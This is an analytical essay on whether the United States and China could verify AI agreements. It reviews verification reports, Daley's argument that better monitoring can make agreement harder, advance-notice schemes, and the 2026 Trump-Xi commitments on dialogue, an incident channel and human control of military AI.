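Under the draft, the coalition would also restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside it, impose sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues include other countries because they expect the next closest developer would catch up within perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

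They acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks of secrets, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist and propose building up to it in stages. A government would have to share much of their fear of extinction to accept these drawbacks, since a narrower red line on weapons assistance wouldn't justify halting the whole field.

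### The Oxford team's pessimistic case

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, assesses which of a range of agreements states could verify under difficult conditions. It assumes that developers can spread training across small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to regulate even that work. A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work if some of them prove too pessimistic.

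| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
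| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits apply when a state shares knowledge or chips that the recipient could misuse. Agreements to cooperate on something are the easiest to verify. Red lines are prohibitions, so they mostly belong in the last two rows.

The Oxford team thinks satellites and spies can reveal the broad scale of another country's computing and power infrastructure, but not the details of what its computers are calculating. Verifying those details requires the inspected country to help prove its own compliance. The proposed data centre, verified by both sides, would reduce the dispute over auditors because each government could check the machines before either sent them anything secret. The report also advises keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors are less likely to discover secrets by accident.

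The argument is fairly convincing on the engineering. Its most hopeful assumption is that governments will put in "five years of serious effort", which requires them to pay for verification equipment before they have agreed on anything to verify.

### A joint paper by Chinese and American researchers

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit behind the IDAIS meetings, published it on 24 November. Its twelve authors come from the United States, China and elsewhere, which matters because each side may suspect a hidden back door in a method that only the other side designed.

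They first turn a broad goal into concrete claims that somebody can check, then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the names, oversight would rely on people with access to staff and records, proof on technical evidence for a particular claim, and infrastructure on the chips and data centres.

These measures could work together. For example, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a developer of verification tools, suggests checking that the model running on certain chips has passed agreed tests. Inspectors from both countries could watch the tests, and sealed hardware could then confirm that the running model is the one tested. If one measure failed, the others might still reveal that the model had been swapped.

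Amodo, which has an interest in selling such tools, says it needs governments and AI developers to decide which claims matter most. Needing that decision is a real obstacle because some tools can check several rules but others work for only one. Without it, engineers may spend years on a device for a rule that no treaty contains.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others and that they need further testing. They want the two countries to do some of this research in a way that both trust. Negotiators would learn more from a shared test of a power sensor than from more general statements about safety.

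### Is it impossible to verify what China does?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, rejected the idea in September 2026. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry, claimed that China had already rejected a slowdown, and warned against handing China the "whole ball game".

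The Oxford report supports him if he meant that nobody can currently verify detailed rules on AI training. Chinese officials would have the same difficulty checking an American company. But the contrast with the Cold War is weaker than he suggests. The United States could not reliably verify a ban on underground nuclear tests in 1963, and better techniques later allowed more kinds of agreement. According to the Oxford report, new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

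The United States can make some checks without China's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups ten methods by the access they require. "National technical means" need little or no help from the suspected country, a second group needs its consent, and a third needs rules about the hardware. With national technical means alone, the United States could probably detect the construction of a very large data centre, but not a model's ability to help a chemist. Sacks's claim is therefore too broad for a limit on very large data centres, but about right for a ban on a capability.

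Rivals want verification when they don't trust each other, so a lack of trust is a poor objection by itself. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust. Each side would accept restraint if it were confident enough that the other was restrained too. This answers the objection about trust, but it depends on the brakes being enforceable, which between great powers usually means that the injured side can retaliate.

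Sacks has better reason to worry about a one-sided outcome. Employees of American companies talk to reporters, and American courts and journalists can expose a secret government programme. A Chinese programme might stay hidden for longer. Even with the same inspection rights, the two countries would not know equally much about each other, so American negotiators could reasonably ask for more intrusive checks, which Chinese negotiators could reasonably refuse.

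American export controls also complicate verification. To give an honest count of its chips, China would have to declare the smuggled ones. It has little reason to do that unless Washington promises not to use the declaration against the buyers. The US Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November.

Chinese statements suggest that Beijing has not ruled out talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. An account linked to Chinese state media said the United States must first show that safety rules bind its own companies equally well. That demand implies the same doubt about American promises that Sacks has about Chinese ones.

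### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, has a subtler objection than Sacks. He thinks verification is possible but that its problems interact, so improving one part can make another worse.

He argues that a government that fears inspectors will learn its secrets limits the data it provides, which leaves the other side less certain of compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to this uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which would give inspectors more access and increase the government's fear.

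Software that finds a forbidden training run among harmless-looking records may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival state can also store the records, so the host state has to guess what future software might extract from them.

One way to express this is with two conditions on the amount of access $a$:

$$q(a) \geq q_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad L(a) \leq L_{\max}.$$

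At access level $a$, inspectors have a chance $q(a)$ of detecting a violation, and the secrets exposed cause the host damage $L(a)$. An agreement needs a level of access where detection is likely enough for the inspectors and the damage is low enough for the host. Suppose inspectors need ten kinds of record and the host can tolerate giving them twelve, so a deal is possible. New software then lets the inspectors manage with seven kinds, but it also lets them learn as much about the host's secrets from six kinds as they used to learn from twelve. The host will now give only six, which is one fewer than the inspectors need, so a deal is no longer possible even though monitoring has improved.

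The minimum acceptable chance of detection is partly a political choice, and opponents can push it up. During the Cold War, scientists knew that a state could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that neither standard followed from the science. He expects the same argument over AI, where critics can treat every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that a treaty is worthless.

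Daley calls his first remedy filterability. Designers should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Designers should also test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. Recent research has measured and reduced such leakage in six limited tasks, but this is still far from protecting a whole treaty against a state.

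He also wants an agreed panel to test possible ways of cheating, with open funding and independent replication. The panel would publish ranges of uncertainty but not its methods. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical doubt whenever an agreement came close. One precedent is the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI verification would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

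The loop seems plausible, but Daley doesn't estimate its strength, and it should affect some methods more than others. An analyst can learn a lot from continuous power readings but almost nothing from a sealed test that releases only a pass or fail, so making such a test more reliable need not expose more secrets. Negotiators can therefore weaken the loop by choosing methods that release little information, although national intelligence agencies will continue to draw conclusions from other sources whatever the treaty allows.

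### Settling for advance notice

States that can't agree on a ban might still agree to warn each other. In Daley's example, the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain amount of compute before it began. They could make these runs as large as they liked, provided they allowed monitoring.

National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that are hard to alter. A secretariat run by both sides would compare narrow extracts from those records with the chip inventory, and could ask for managed access if the two didn't match. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Other countries that host chips would also have to cooperate.

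The verifier still has to find hidden runs, which is no easier than under a ban, but a state gains less by hiding a run it is free to carry out openly. If the gain from concealment is a third of the penalty, the necessary chance of detection is 25 per cent under the earlier formula. A country also avoids the expense of an emergency response to a surprise.

Daley says this bargain fails if either side thinks a small lead could become permanent, because the leader then has no reason to give a warning that helps its rival catch up. That belief is common in Washington, where Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". Like a training ceiling, a notice rule also misses any capability that a model gains by using more compute for each answer.

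Advance notice would create the inventories, records and working relationships that a later prohibition would need, but it is not itself a red line, since a developer could announce a forbidden capability and then build it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a review of three types of nuclear agreement, supports starting this way, recommending that governments first build an incomplete system with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once they want to. Governments would also need secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. The review concludes that such preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI to levels that nuclear arms control managed successfully.

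Confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidents, require even less. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) cites the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two countries also agreed on ways to reduce the risk of crises at sea. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

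### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting incidents, and an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions. None of these has a public means of verification.

They negotiated in a poor year for arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, still suspects that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on other AI or nuclear questions.

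Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The announcements commit the two sides to exchange views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other.

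The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Senior officials had mostly been contacting each other directly. Even a working channel would carry only what a government chose to report. If the United States heard nothing, it could not tell whether China had had no incidents, had missed one or had kept quiet, though it could at least use the channel to ask.

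The dialogue may prove more useful for verification. In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two governments that use similar tests would find it easier to write a rule that means the same thing to both, though exchanging methods does not let either government test the other country's models.

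Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This goes further than the position Xi and President Biden endorsed in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA found that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a much vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

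TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They would first have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person has to do, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in some sense. The rival sees only the attack, and the records of who authorised it are inside a military command system, probably the last place either country would admit inspectors. The Oxford report's low rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons seems right in this case, even after years of research.

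The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes unofficial proposals by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution to make the rule clearer. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" that would stop the two governments from using the term for different degrees of automation. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The two sides would need a shared definition to agree that a violation had happened, but the definition itself would not reveal violations.

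The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government work with China on guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and use the talks to begin preparing verification measures. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years and to produce a flexible set of arrangements, such as technical channels between expert bodies with political oversight, rather than a single arms-control treaty.
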